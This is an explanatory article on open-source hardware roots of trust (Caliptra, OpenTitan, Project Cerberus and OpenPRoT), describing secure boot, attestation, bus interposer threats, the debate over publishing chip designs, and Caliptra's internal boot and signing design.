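# Open-source silicon roots of trust: Caliptra, OpenTitan and Project Cerberus

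## What is a silicon root of trust, and why publish its design?

A silicon root of trust is a small piece of hardware, and the first code that runs on it, that the rest of a device relies on without checking. It starts the device from known code, holds the device's secret keys, and signs statements about what the device is running. The glossary entry *roots of trust* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a root of trust as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." Most modern phones, laptops and servers contain one in some form. Vendors have traditionally kept the designs secret or shown them only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

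Three projects develop their designs openly instead. Project Cerberus protects the firmware of server components against tampering. Microsoft contributed it in 2017 to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs. OpenTitan is a complete design for a security chip, maintained by the British non-profit lowRISC. It reached commercially available Chromebooks by March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into their own data-center processors and accelerators. Mark Russinovich and Bryan Kelly of Microsoft announced it in 2022 jointly with AMD, Google and NVIDIA.

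### From power-on to a signed report

When a processor powers on, it runs several layers of firmware before the operating system. Firmware is the low-level code that sets up memory, devices and security settings. Each layer starts the next, so someone who alters an early layer controls every later one, including any program that might look for the alteration. NIST's project page *Roots of Trust* says more generally that a flaw in any underlying component can defeat software protections.

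The lowest layer is boot code in ROM, which is fixed when the chip is made and cannot be patched later. The chip also has fuses, a type of memory in which each bit can be set only once, where the manufacturer stores keys, key hashes, and settings. In secure boot, the ROM code checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware, typically against a public key whose hash is in the fuses, and runs that firmware only if the signature is valid. That firmware then checks the next stage in the same way.

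A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, which the device records before the code runs. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing one digit of the file produces a very different string, so the hash can be used to identify the file. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* distinguishes secure boot, which refuses to run a stage that fails its check, from measured boot, which only writes each hash to a protected place for someone to examine later. It is useful to do both because an old firmware release with a known vulnerability still carries its maker's valid signature, and will pass secure boot unless the device also blocks old versions. Someone who examines the measurements can still identify the old release by its hash.

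The Internet Engineering Task Force document *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, supplies much of the vocabulary used here. It gives the example of a machine with ROM, a bootloader and an operating-system kernel. The ROM code measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. The bootloader must not be able to rewrite the record of its own measurement, so the ROM code either signs that record or stores it where the bootloader cannot change it. The ROM is part of the root of trust because nothing measures it, so somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it.

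The record should also include settings. A debug mode that lets an operator read a chip's raw registers can undo the other protections without changing any firmware hash, so the project's specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, includes such modes among the things to measure.

In attestation, the device signs a report of its identity and the code and settings it started with, then sends it to a verifier, which checks the report and decides whether to trust the device. The verifier checks the signature, compares the recorded measurements with a list of known-good values, and makes sure the report is fresh, commonly by sending a random number that the device must include. Birkholz and colleagues assign the checking and the final decision to separate roles, though one organization can hold both.

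### On the board or inside the processor

Some roots of trust, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), are separate chips on the circuit board. A TPM stores measurements and releases secrets to the processor only when those measurements are correct, but it relies on another component to supply the measurements. Russinovich and Kelly explain that the wires between the two have historically been a weak point because an attacker with physical access can falsify measurements or read secrets in transit.

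CHIPS Alliance, the consortium that hosts Caliptra, argues for embedding the root of trust in a larger chip, such as the processor. It says a reasonably skilled attacker can defeat detection by a separate chip with an interposer, a device that sits on the bus and alters the traffic, while an embedded block is a much harder target because it has no exposed bus wires to reach. The drawback of embedding is less independence from the processor's maker. A server maker can buy a separate security chip from a different company, but an embedded block comes only as part of someone else's system on a chip (SoC), a whole processor, accelerator or controller on one piece of silicon.

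Caliptra is embedded in a larger chip, while Cerberus began with separate controllers. OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes both a standalone chip, Earl Grey, and a block for use inside a larger chip, Darjeeling.

### Who stands behind the report

Suppose a company wants to run its AI model on a rented server without letting the server's owner copy the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights may be the company's most valuable property. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for such cases, in which the company delivers the weights encrypted. The server's hardware produces attestation evidence, and a key-release service checks it before the approved program can read the weights. The program reads them inside protected memory that the server's administrators cannot access.

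According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a model owner wants to keep its weights confidential without having to trust the service provider. Attestation partly achieves this, but the model owner still relies on at least six parties behind the signed report.

A verifier checks the signature on a chip's report with the chip's public key, but anyone can generate a pair of keys. A certificate ties the pair to a genuine chip, and it is only as trustworthy as the work of whoever wrote the chip's secret and certified its identity, often the chipmaker or a contractor. (Caliptra derives its signing keys from such a secret using a scheme called DICE.) If the secret leaked on the production line, anyone who had it could use a laptop to sign a report that passes verification. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require the service provider to guarantee that the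 root of trust's private key has not leaked. A provider that bought its chips from another company can do little more than pass on that company's assurance. CHIPS Alliance calls security during manufacturing critical but places it outside the Caliptra specification.

Relying on the measurements means trusting the company that signed the firmware. That company usually also supplies the known-good values, so a match shows that the chip booted an official release, but the release may still contain a vulnerability or a back door.

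The signature and the stored measurements are reliable only if the circuit that produces them is designed correctly and the integrator, the company that builds the design into its own chip, connects it correctly. In Caliptra's simpler configuration, the surrounding SoC supplies the hashes of the code it boots. If an integration error makes one of those hashes wrong, Caliptra still produces a valid signature over the incorrect measurement.

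The factory had to make the chip the integrator ordered, without additions. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, quotes earlier work that distinguishes two ways to cheat: the designer of a block can hide a function in it, or the manufacturer can alter the circuit during fabrication.

The remaining party is the operator, which houses the machine. According to the table of responsibilities in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator has no access to unencrypted weights, keys or working memory, but the system relies on it for availability and for launching the workload correctly. The same page excludes physical attacks and side channels from the system's protections. Side channels are ways to learn secrets from power use, timing or emissions. The company must therefore still trust the operator not to open the case and attach a probe. It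 must also trust the administrator of the key-release service, so it has an obvious reason to run that service itself.

Bellemare breaks the reliance down differently, into six assumptions about an attested chip:

- the design is secure;
- the factory followed it;
- nobody learned the root secret during manufacture;
- nobody holding the chip can extract the secret cheaply;
- computations do not leak data through side channels;
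- nobody can forge an attestation.

Publishing the design lets outsiders examine the first of these directly. They can also study the countermeasures against extraction and leakage, though a real chip may behave differently from its source. But they learn almost nothing about what happened on the production line.

### What "open" can mean

A project can publish only a specification, which describes what the chip should do and lets other companies build compatible chips. To see what the logic does, a reader needs the register-transfer level (RTL) code, the source text from which design software generates a digital circuit. The ROM and firmware source code shows what runs on that logic, and test results show how thoroughly the project tested it. Projects seldom publish the physical layout, the drawing that the factory works from, partly because it incorporates the factory's process design kit,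 the usually confidential rules and component library for one manufacturing process.

OpenTitan publishes its hardware designs, software and tools under the permissive Apache 2.0 license and makes its nightly test results public. It reserves advanced integration guides, checklists and security certification documents for paying members. The license also lets a company modify the design and keep the changes private, so a product containing OpenTitan may not match the public source. CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra's RTL and firmware and intends adopters to use them unmodified, but the project does not cover analog circuits, factory-specific components or physical countermeasures.

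Even an open block usually depends on closed parts. OpenTitan's fuse controller is open source, but the fuse memory underneath is proprietary and differs between factory processes, according to documentation in the repository of Open Secura, a Google-hosted project. In the Baochip-1x, a security chip by the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang and the company Crossbar, everything that computes on data is public, but the internal bus, the USB interface and the analog parts are closed. Huang argues in bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* that the closed parts are effectively wires, since data should pass through them unchanged, but concedes that he cannot definitively rule out a back door in them.

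Researchers have gone further on older manufacturing processes. *Basilisk* (2024) presents a Linux-capable chip with open RTL, open design tools and an open process kit at 130 nanometers, roughly the technology of the early 2000s. A third party can reproduce its layout and check that the layout is logically equivalent to the source. This is not yet possible for data-center processors, which use far finer processes. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) reports that commercial design tools still clearly outperform open ones, and that the main obstacles are the lack of open kits for advanced processes and the difficulty of designing open high-speed interfaces.

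### The argument over publication

The oldest argument for openness comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must stay safe even if the enemy captures the system, so only the key should need to be secret. Bellemare applies this principle to chips and argues against the industry habit of adding needless elements to a design to confuse reverse engineers. This kind of secrecy slows attackers down while it lasts, but it also keeps independent researchers from finding out how strong the protection is.

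The companies behind these designs have more practical reasons for publishing them. A cloud provider buys processors, network cards and drives from many vendors, and if each has its own root of trust, the provider has to understand and check each one separately. CHIPS Alliance wants one shared implementation so that identity and measurement work the same way everywhere, and vendors do not each start from scratch, repeating one another's mistakes. Google emphasizes that customers can buy an OpenTitan chip from a commercial partner or have one made, which makes it possible for several suppliers to offer the same part. The March 2026 announcement named one producer, Nuvoton.

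Attackers can read published source code too, and publishing it may count against a chip in certification. As Huang understands Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, evaluators score a flaw as more serious if public source code makes it easier to find and exploit. Banks and governments buy certified chips, so this scoring pushes vendors to keep their source code secret. OpenTitan still advertises security-certified designs.

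Public review of the Baochip-1x turned up a plausible weakness for free, but only after the first wafers had been made. A reader who had looked through the RTL commented under Huang's announcement that Crossbar's encryption block appeared to use a form of masking (a defense against power analysis) that researchers had shown in 2005 to be insecure. Huang, who had neither designed nor reviewed the block, found this believable and pointed to a separate software method that he uses for encryption. Crossbar later published a response. A software project could have sent everyone a correction, but a flaw in fabricated logic stays in every chip sold, and it affects every vendor that uses the same block.

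Huang himself raises a more basic objection to the case for openness. In bunnie studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* he concludes that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware." Users can hash a downloaded program to confirm that it is the one experts reviewed, but they have no equivalent check for chips. Comparing a finished chip with its design generally requires destroying the chip, and couriers, warehouse staff and customs officials all handle the device before its owner does.

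That conclusion seems too strong. *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, a conference talk on the same theme, makes the more defensible claim that open source is necessary but far from sufficient. Reviewers can find honest design mistakes in the source even if no one can inspect the chip. Publishing the design does much less to protect against a deliberate substitution at the factory. It also doesn't open up the rest of the processor, which, as *Basilisk* points out, is usually closed even when the root of trust is open. An open root of trust can accurately report the hash of a piece of firmware even if no outsider has read that firmware.

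## How did Project Cerberus protect server firmware, and what followed it?

Microsoft announced Project Cerberus, the oldest of the three projects, in November 2017, on the day it declared the open designs of its Project Olympus servers complete. It proposed Cerberus as an industry standard for protecting the flash memory that stores a server's firmware. Much of that firmware comes from other companies. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but software can rewrite it, and an attacker who alters the firmware can keep control of the server even after the owner reinstalls the operating system.

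The first draft of the specification covered the motherboard's firmware, including the UEFI BIOS, which starts the main processor, and option ROMs, which hold start-up code for add-in cards. This also included the firmware of the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that administrators use to restart and diagnose a server remotely. Microsoft wanted to later extend the specification to drives, network cards and graphics processors.

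### Guarding the flash

A Cerberus chip is a microcontroller on the SPI bus, the set of wires over which a processor reads its firmware from flash. When the server powers on, Cerberus holds the processor in reset so that it runs nothing. Cerberus then reads the firmware, checks it against the Platform Firmware Manifest, a list of authorized versions, and releases the processor only if the firmware passes.

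Cerberus then stays between the processor and the flash and filters what the processor tries to write, so malware with administrator rights on the server cannot simply overwrite the firmware. *Project Cerberus*, a chapter in an online guide to firmware security, lists separate areas of flash for the active firmware, incoming updates and a recovery copy. An update stays in its own area until Cerberus has checked it. If the active firmware is corrupt, Cerberus can restore the recovery copy.

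These steps correspond to the three functions in SP 800-193, NIST's guidelines on firmware resiliency. Protection keeps firmware and critical data intact, for instance by authenticating updates. Detection finds corruption or unauthorized changes, and recovery restores a good state. *Platform Security Overview* (Andersen and Edery, 2021) explains that the guidelines base these functions on three roots of trust, for update, detection and recovery. The document is an unfinished draft for the Open Compute Project (OCP), edited at Google and NVIDIA. One chip can fill all three roles. The draft adds a rule that recovery must not leave a device less secure than an ordinary update could. Otherwise, an attacker could deliberately corrupt the firmware to make the server revert to an old version with a known vulnerability.

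Microsoft called Cerberus "NIST 800-193 compliant" from the first announcement, when 800-193 was still a draft. NIST had released the draft for comment as *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2017), and Microsoft was still sending feedback on it. NIST published the final version in May 2018. It contains guidelines and recommendations, so "compliant" describes the features of a design and does not mean that NIST has tested the design.

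### Checking the other devices on the board

A server also contains network cards, drives and accelerators that run their own firmware, and one chip on the motherboard cannot sit in front of every flash memory. The Cerberus specification therefore allows a hierarchy in which each device has its own root of trust and a main one on the motherboard checks the others.

Andersen and Edery describe how this can work before the devices start. The main root of trust, which may be a Cerberus chip, holds a network card in reset and sends a challenge to the card's root of trust. The card returns its measurements, and the main root of trust compares them with a stored policy. If they match, it releases the card. If they do not, it can keep the card in reset, raise an alert or start a recovery. It should also detect when the card resets later and repeat the check. An outside verifier can afterwards request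 everything the main root of trust collected.

Some devices cannot respond to a challenge while in reset, so the draft also allows collection after they have booted. Waiting until then is simpler, but a compromised card will already have run.

In both arrangements, the outside verifier relies on the main root of trust to report the other devices' measurements accurately. For owners who do not want that, the draft offers an alternative in which the BMC passes the verifier's challenge to each device and returns the signed answers. The BMC does not have the devices' keys, so it cannot forge the answers and can at worst fail to deliver them. With this alternative, however, nothing on the board stops a bad device from starting.

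### What Microsoft published

Microsoft's 2017 contribution to OCP consisted of draft specifications. Microsoft (2018) then said it was "on the verge of contributing the hardware implementation." The source code followed in March 2020. That May, Microsoft's Kushagra Vaid announced the release to the OCP community in *Accelerating open source and hardware innovation to meet data and security demands*. His list includes system processes, platform and reference architectures, tools and firmware source, but not a chip design.

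The firmware release was also deliberately incomplete. According to its README file, *Project Cerberus* (2020), most of the code is independent of the device it runs on, and users must add the code for their particular chip. The release supported Linux, for development and testing only, and FreeRTOS, a small operating system for microcontrollers. An outsider could read the core logic, compile it on a PC and run the unit tests, but could not build the firmware of a working Cerberus chip from the published files alone.

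Cerberus is therefore open in a narrower sense than OpenTitan or Caliptra. Each microcontroller's maker kept its RTL, boot ROM and key-storage circuits private. Vaid named Intel, AMD, Broadcom, Nuvoton, Mellanox and NXP as partners on the project and expected products in 2020. The specification is not tied to any processor, so a server maker could choose among chip vendors, but it had to trust the chosen vendor's silicon without being able to inspect its design.

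Microsoft's own use of Cerberus is the one documented in detail. *Project Cerberus*, a page in Microsoft's Azure documentation, describes a chip identity whose certificate chain leads back to a Microsoft certificate authority. Cerberus reports its measurements to Azure's Host Attestation Service, which admits a server to the fleet only if the measurements are valid. Russinovich and Kelly add that Azure uses Cerberus to keep malware from persisting in the BMC.

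This arrangement mainly reduces Microsoft's reliance on its suppliers. Microsoft can reject a server with altered firmware even if the altered part's maker built no protection into it. A customer who rents the server gains less independence, because Microsoft certifies the chip, runs the service that checks it and decides whether the result is good enough.

Microsoft has since built on Cerberus to make firmware for a hardware security module, a chip that encrypts and signs data without exposing the keys. Microsoft plans to install the chip in every new server in its data centers. The firmware, available in the 2026 repository *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, includes Cerberus's core code for cryptography and attestation. Unlike the 2020 release, the repository also includes the code specific to the chip and instructions for building a complete firmware image. Outsiders can therefore see much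 more of how this chip behaves than they could with Cerberus, though the repository doesn't include the circuit design.

### The weakness of a separate chip

The main technical objection to Cerberus is that the wires around it can be tampered with. Someone who can open the server can insert an interposer, a small device that tampers with the bus. CHIPS Alliance warns about these devices in its case for embedded roots of trust.

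An attacker can put the interposer in two places. If it sits between Cerberus and the flash, it can return the genuine firmware when Cerberus performs its check and altered firmware when the processor reads it a moment later. Cerberus has some chance of catching this because the altered code still passes through it. The attack is easier if the interposer sits between Cerberus and the processor. Cerberus reads the genuine flash, finds nothing wrong and releases the processor, which then receives the attacker's code from a device that Cerberus cannot detect. The resulting attestation is correctly signed, but it describes the genuine firmware rather than the code the processor ran.

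Microsoft's original list of threats, from 2017, included "malicious insiders with administrative privilege or access to hardware." Cerberus protects against an insider who uses a clip-on programmer to rewrite the flash chip, since the next check will find the change. It is much weaker against one who leaves extra hardware behind. Microsoft has also narrowed its claim about the supply chain, from "supply chain attacks" in the 2017 list to "certain types of supply chain attacks" in the Azure documentation.

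Google had chosen the same position on the board for its own security chip. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* describes it as a single-chip SPI interposer between the flash and the processor, intended to verify integrity from the first instruction. But an attacker can also use an interposer, placing a chip next to the security chip on the bus to undo whatever the security chip does.

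Intel's Boot Guard already avoided this weakness. It uses microcode, the low-level instructions built into the processor, to check the firmware after it has crossed the bus, so it would detect a swap by an interposer on the way. The *Project Cerberus* chapter compares the two and says Boot Guard can mitigate bus attacks. But Boot Guard covers only the main processor's firmware, while Cerberus also covers the BMC and defines how to update and recover firmware. Boot Guard is also closed and works only on Intel's processors.

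Another option is to keep the separate chip and protect the connection to it with cryptography. Russinovich and Kelly did this for the connection between a processor and its TPM in Project Kirkland, a joint effort with Google, Infineon and Intel. Firmware updates at both ends let the processor authenticate itself and keep secrets encrypted in transit. This works because a TPM has its own processor and keys. An ordinary flash chip has neither, so it cannot take part in such an exchange.

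By 2022, according to Russinovich and Kelly, threat models were changing to restrict even administrators with physical access to the hardware. That favored putting a root of trust inside each chip, where it can check the copy of the firmware the chip is about to run. An attacker on the external wires can still corrupt the firmware and stop the chip from booting, but can no longer send one version to the root of trust and another to the processor. Caliptra was meant to be an open root of trust of this kind.

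Servers still need board-level protection when some chips have an embedded block, because a chip that cannot boot needs something outside it to supply good firmware, and older components have no embedded block. Andersen and Edery accept a combination in which an internal root of trust takes the measurements and a separate chip handles updates and recovery. Microsoft (2025) used both levels in the server architecture it presented at the Hot Chips conference, with Caliptra inside the chips and a platform root of trust on a separate control module.

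### Hydra and a more secure management controller

The BMC is an attractive target because it has privileged connections into the processor for collecting debugging data. Cerberus can ensure that the BMC starts with authorized firmware, but an attacker may still take over that firmware while it runs and use those connections.

Microsoft and the chipmaker Nuvoton designed Hydra, a BMC with a built-in root of trust, to limit the damage. Russinovich and Kelly describe a one-way bridge from the root of trust to the rest of the controller. The root of trust uses this bridge to monitor the BMC's activity and control its access to security-related peripherals. For example, it can grant temporary access to a debugging interface only after the BMC has attested to its state. The root of trust also has a DICE identity with hardware-managed keys.

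The 2022 announcement included no deployment date and no commitment to publish the design. The control module in Microsoft's 2025 architecture contains a secure management controller, which is the role Hydra was designed for. Hydra does little to change reliance on vendors, because its owner gets a better-protected BMC but still has to trust Microsoft and Nuvoton about what is in it.

### OpenPRoT

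OpenPRoT is a more direct successor to the published part of Cerberus. It is an open-source firmware stack for platform roots of trust, written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. CHIPS Alliance (2025) reported its launch at the OCP summit in October 2025. By January 2026 it was one of the alliance's graduated, or official, projects, according to *CHIPS Alliance 2025* (Mains, 2026).

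The OpenPRoT project objects that existing products each use custom interfaces, which makes it expensive for customers to change suppliers. Its *Introduction* describes a layered design meant to address this. The lowest layer hides the differences between chips, so the services above it can stay the same when the hardware changes. Those services use standard protocols, SPDM for attestation and PLDM for firmware updates. The firmware can itself check other devices on the board, which is useful without a network connection, or it can leave the decision to a remote verifier.

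For processors that boot from flash, OpenPRoT supports two main layouts:

| Layout | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | The root of trust sits on the bus, as in Cerberus. It passes reads through and intercepts writes, which it may replay to the flash if policy allows. | The wiring and the chip limit the bus speed, and the flash must be twice the normal size to hold two versions. |
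| Two flash chips | A switch connects the processor to one flash chip at a time, and the root of trust controls the switch. | The board needs two identical flash chips and very short connections. |

OpenPRoT prefers the second layout for most products. The processor reads directly from the selected chip, and an update can go to the other chip before the switch selects it. Both layouts still have exposed wires. The project includes physical attacks in its threat model but leaves each integrator to analyze them for its own hardware and document the countermeasures. A later version is due to support processors that have no flash and receive their firmware as a stream.

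At OCP's European summit in April 2026, speakers from AMD, Google and the firmware company 9elements demonstrated OpenPRoT and introduced a standard connector for root-of-trust modules (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). The connector goes on the DC-SCM, a removable control module that carries a server's BMC and security hardware. Vaid pointed out in 2020 that such modules would let different companies use the same server board with their own choice of BMC and root of trust. With the new connector, a buyer could in principle replace the root of trust and keep the rest of the module.

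In August 2026, OpenPRoT's specification was still at version 0.5 and labeled a work in progress. Its resiliency chapter explains the three NIST functions that Microsoft built Cerberus to provide. But in the June documentation, the sections on how to provide them for the root of trust itself and for connected devices contained only "TBD".

OpenPRoT also relies on others for the hardware. It assumes that the chip's boot ROM has no vulnerabilities and that nobody can extract the secrets in the chip's fuses, and it does not cover factory provisioning. The project prefers open silicon, but an unofficial guide, *OpenPRoT*, lists chips from ASPEED, a Taiwanese maker of management controllers, as the hardware targets. A server owner who runs OpenPRoT on a closed chip can read the firmware and may find it easier to switch suppliers, but still depends on the current supplier for the ROM, the circuit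 and the first keys.

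## How does Caliptra work inside a data-center chip?

Caliptra works inside the chip whose firmware it measures, which avoids the exposed wires that let an interposer deceive Cerberus. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project within OCP in 2022. The name is Spanish for root cap, the tissue at the tip of a plant's root. OCP still publishes the major revisions of the specification, but CHIPS Alliance now hosts the source code and its documentation.

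Anyone may build Caliptra into a chip, attend its meetings or, after signing a license agreement, contribute code. According to CHIPS Alliance, only the four founding companies sit on the technical committee, which decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. If each company has one vote, three must agree, so any two can block a change. The committee also controls the project's governance and the licensing of its trademark. Other chipmakers can propose changes but can't vote on them.

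The founders kept the scope small, partly because competing companies agree more easily on a short list of functions. They prioritized chips that handle customers' unencrypted data, such as processors, graphics processors, network cards and drives. Version 2.0 extended the range to simpler parts, including memory modules and power supplies.

### The hardware

Caliptra's processor is a VeeR EL2, a simple 32-bit core that uses the open RISC-V instruction set and executes instructions in order. Separate circuits, called accelerators, do the heavy cryptographic work. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* lists accelerators for elliptic-curve signatures, several hash functions, AES encryption, post-quantum algorithms and HMAC, a keyed hash that Caliptra uses to derive one key from another.

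The keys sit in the key vault, which has 24 numbered slots that software cannot read. To sign something, the firmware gives the signature accelerator the number of the slot to use. The accelerator reads the key from the vault and returns only the signature. Key derivation works the same way, except that the accelerator writes the result directly into another slot. An attacker who takes over the firmware may therefore be able to misuse a key that is still in the vault, but cannot copy it and use it on another machine.

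Measurements go into 32 registers of 384 bits each. Software cannot write a chosen value into one of these registers. It can only extend it, which means that the hardware computes

new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement).

One register can represent a long sequence of measurements this way, and changing, dropping or reordering any of them gives a different final value. The boot code also locks the most important registers so that later software cannot clear them.

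The rest of the chip communicates with Caliptra through a mailbox, a block of shared memory with a few control registers. A component reads the lock register, which reserves the mailbox if it is free. It then writes a command code, the length of its data and the data, and sets a register that signals Caliptra to start. The internal bus labels each request with the identity of the component that made it, so another component cannot read or alter the exchange. The mailbox holds 256 KiB in version 2.1.

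Caliptra also needs values from the chip's fuses, including the encrypted seed of its Unique Device Secret (UDS), the hash of the keys that may sign its firmware, a list of revoked keys and the oldest firmware version it should accept. In the simpler configuration, the surrounding SoC copies these values into Caliptra's registers at each boot, and the registers then lock. A chipmaker that wants certification under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, must use a fixed hardware circuit to copy the most sensitive values. Evaluators then don't have to examine the SoC's own boot code.

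When the chip enters debug mode, the hardware erases Caliptra's secrets and replaces them with publicly known test values, so an engineer can inspect the chip without learning the real keys.

Caliptra takes up little space, about a quarter of a square millimeter in a modern manufacturing process, according to CHIPS Alliance (2024). *Caliptra 2.1*, by Bryan Kelly of Microsoft (posting as Bryankel, 2025), gives a total of 1,640,145 logic gates for the complete subsystem. About 62% of them, or roughly a million, belong to the cryptographic accelerators, the key vault and the logic that moves keys between them. The rest make up the processor cores, the interfaces to the SoC and the recovery circuits.

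### From reset to running firmware

A cold boot is one that starts with the power off. In the simpler configuration, it goes like this:

1. The power-on logic starts the SoC's boot ROM. A small circuit in Caliptra signals that it is ready for the fuse values, and the SoC copies them in. Only when the SoC reports that it has finished does the circuit release Caliptra's processor.
2. Caliptra's ROM clears its memory and gives each cryptographic function a calculation with a known answer. A wrong answer stops the boot.
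3. A dedicated engine decrypts the UDS into the key vault, along with any random value that the chip's owner has added. It uses a key that only the hardware knows. The ROM then erases that key and the fuse registers, so no later code can repeat the decryption before the next cold boot.
4. The ROM derives the chip's identity keys and erases each secret as soon as it is no longer needed.
5. The ROM announces that it is ready for firmware. Until the firmware arrives, it accepts up to eight measurements of code and settings that the SoC has already loaded. A ninth causes a fatal error, because Caliptra would otherwise sign an incomplete record.
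6. The SoC puts Caliptra's firmware in the mailbox, and the ROM checks it.
7. The ROM measures the first mutable code, a small program that is the first part of Caliptra anyone can change after manufacture. It derives keys for this program, signs a certificate for them and starts it.
8. The first mutable code does the same for the runtime firmware, the program that serves the rest of the chip. It withholds its own secret from the runtime.

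The firmware check in step 6 covers both programs with four signatures. The firmware package has a header containing the hash of a table of contents, which contains the hash of each program. The chip's vendor and its owner each sign only the header, once with an elliptic-curve key and once with a post-quantum key. After checking those signatures, the ROM only has to compare hashes. It also rejects a package if the vendor's key has been revoked or the version is older than the fuses allow, as CHIPS Alliance describes in its account of the ROM.

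The split between the two programs lets Caliptra replace its runtime without restarting the server, so cloud providers can update it without interrupting customers. Caliptra cannot replace the first mutable code this way, because the new code would need a new certificate and the ROM has already erased the keys that could sign one. Keeping those keys after boot would allow such an update but would give attackers more time to misuse them.

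Caliptra finishes the boot and creates its certificate chain in less than 200 milliseconds at 400 MHz. Its processor then sleeps until a command arrives.

### Recording measurements and requesting signatures

The SoC's own firmware continues the chain that its ROM began. Each stage loads the next one, checks it, sends its hash to Caliptra and only then runs it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* defines the commands for this. The basic command, STASH_MEASUREMENT, carries a 48-byte hash, a short label and a version number. It is meant for code that changes rarely, so its format should stay the same even if more elaborate commands change.

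A component requests a signed report of the registers by sending a command with a 32-byte random number supplied by the verifier. Caliptra hashes the contents of all 32 registers together with the random number and signs the result. The verifier also needs a log of the individual measurements, because a register holds only their combined hash. The log doesn't need protection, because the verifier can recompute the register's value from it and detect any false or missing entry.

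Caliptra keeps two records of its own firmware, one of the current version and one of every version since power-on. A server might start with version A, then update to a vulnerable version B and later to a repaired version C, all without restarting. A report of only the first and current versions would not show that B had run, yet B could have caused lasting harm, for instance by altering measurements that the runtime keeps in ordinary memory. The second record, a cumulative register, shows that B ran because the first mutable code extends it before each new runtime starts, and B cannot undo that entry.

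If Caliptra's firmware fails to load, the SoC may still need to boot so engineers can find out why. The SoC can then send Caliptra a command to disable attestation. Caliptra replaces the secret behind its signing key with zeros and derives a new key from that. Caliptra can still produce signatures, but they no longer match the certificate chain, so a verifier will reject them. Only a cold reset restores the real key.

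### Signing for other parts of the chip

Other parts of the chip often need to prove their identity too. For example, a server's main root of trust may challenge a network card before letting it start. The card's firmware can exchange messages using SPDM, the standard attestation protocol, but it should not hold a private key that an attacker could steal. Caliptra therefore offers a signing service called the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), named after a programming interface defined by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body.

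The DPE keeps a component's measurements in a record called a context. It derives a signing key from these measurements and the runtime's own secret, and issues a certificate that lists the measurements. When the network card receives a challenge, its firmware passes the challenge to the DPE, which signs it and returns the signature. If the measurements have changed since the DPE issued the certificate, the DPE no longer allows the use of the old key. A fresh signature is therefore evidence that the measurements in the certificate are current.

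The same keys can protect stored secrets, although Caliptra does not lock up the secrets itself. A TPM, for example, can hold a disk password and release it only to a chip that can sign with a particular DPE key. Updates can make the password unavailable after a restart. If a processor has moved from microcode A to B to C without restarting, its DPE key depends on all three. After a restart it loads only C, so the key is different and the TPM does not release the password.

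To avoid this, the chip can have the DPE compute, before the restart, the public key the chip will have if it boots directly into C, and then have the TPM lock the password to that key. This works only if Caliptra's own firmware stays the same, because one version cannot compute another version's secret. If a Caliptra update is also waiting, the chip has to install it first.

As with the registers, these signatures are only as accurate as the measurements that other code supplied.

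### Passive mode and subsystem mode

How much the verifier has to trust depends on how the chipmaker integrates Caliptra. Versions 1.x had only what is now called passive mode, in which Caliptra records and signs while the chipmaker's own security engine controls what may run. Later 1.x firmware could compare the SoC's firmware with a signed list of up to 127 hashes, but the SoC did not have to supply the list or act on the result.

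Version 2.0 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra takes over more of the security engine's work with the help of several other open components.

| | Passive mode | Subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to run the SoC's firmware | The chipmaker's security engine makes it. | Caliptra makes it, and the rest of the chip must enforce it. |
| Secret fuse values | The SoC copies them into Caliptra. | Caliptra's hardware reads them through an open fuse controller. |
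| Caliptra's firmware | The SoC puts it in the mailbox. | A component on the board, typically the BMC, streams it in. |
| Random numbers | The chipmaker may use its own generator, though CHIPS Alliance discourages this in finished products. | The chipmaker must use Caliptra's generator. |
| Update and recovery | Another part of the chip or board handles them. | Caliptra and the control unit handle them. |

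The most important addition is the manufacturer control unit, a second microcontroller for work that differs from chip to chip. Each SoC has its own clocks to start, memories to prepare and protocols to support. Running the code for these tasks on a separate processor lets a chipmaker customize it without changing Caliptra's own firmware.

At power-on, the control unit's ROM sets up I3C, a two-wire bus to the rest of the board, and releases Caliptra from reset. It then passes Caliptra the non-secret fuse values and tells it to begin downloading. The BMC sends three files in a fixed order: Caliptra's firmware, a signed manifest with the hashes of the SoC's firmware, and the control unit's firmware. The control unit's firmware goes into memory that the control unit cannot access yet. Caliptra hashes this firmware and, if the hash matches the one in the manifest, opens the memory and lets the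 control unit run the firmware.

After that, the control unit fetches the firmware for the rest of the chip and requests Caliptra's approval for each piece. The chip does not need its own flash memory for this. The files cross exposed wires, but Caliptra checks the copies that arrive inside the chip.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes the control unit's software as a kit that chipmakers extend with drivers and applications for their own hardware. The kit supplies the standard protocols for attestation and firmware updates. It is written in Rust and runs on Tock, an open-source operating system that isolates programs from one another.

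Subsystem mode reduces how much a verifier has to rely on the chipmaker's closed security engine, but doesn't eliminate that reliance. The control unit's ROM is specific to each chipmaker and reports its own measurement to Caliptra, so somebody has to vouch for it. When Caliptra approves a piece of firmware, it sets a bit that drives a wire, and the chip's designers must enforce the approval by connecting that wire so that nothing runs without the signal. Outside the subsystem, CHIPS Alliance can only recommend how to do this.

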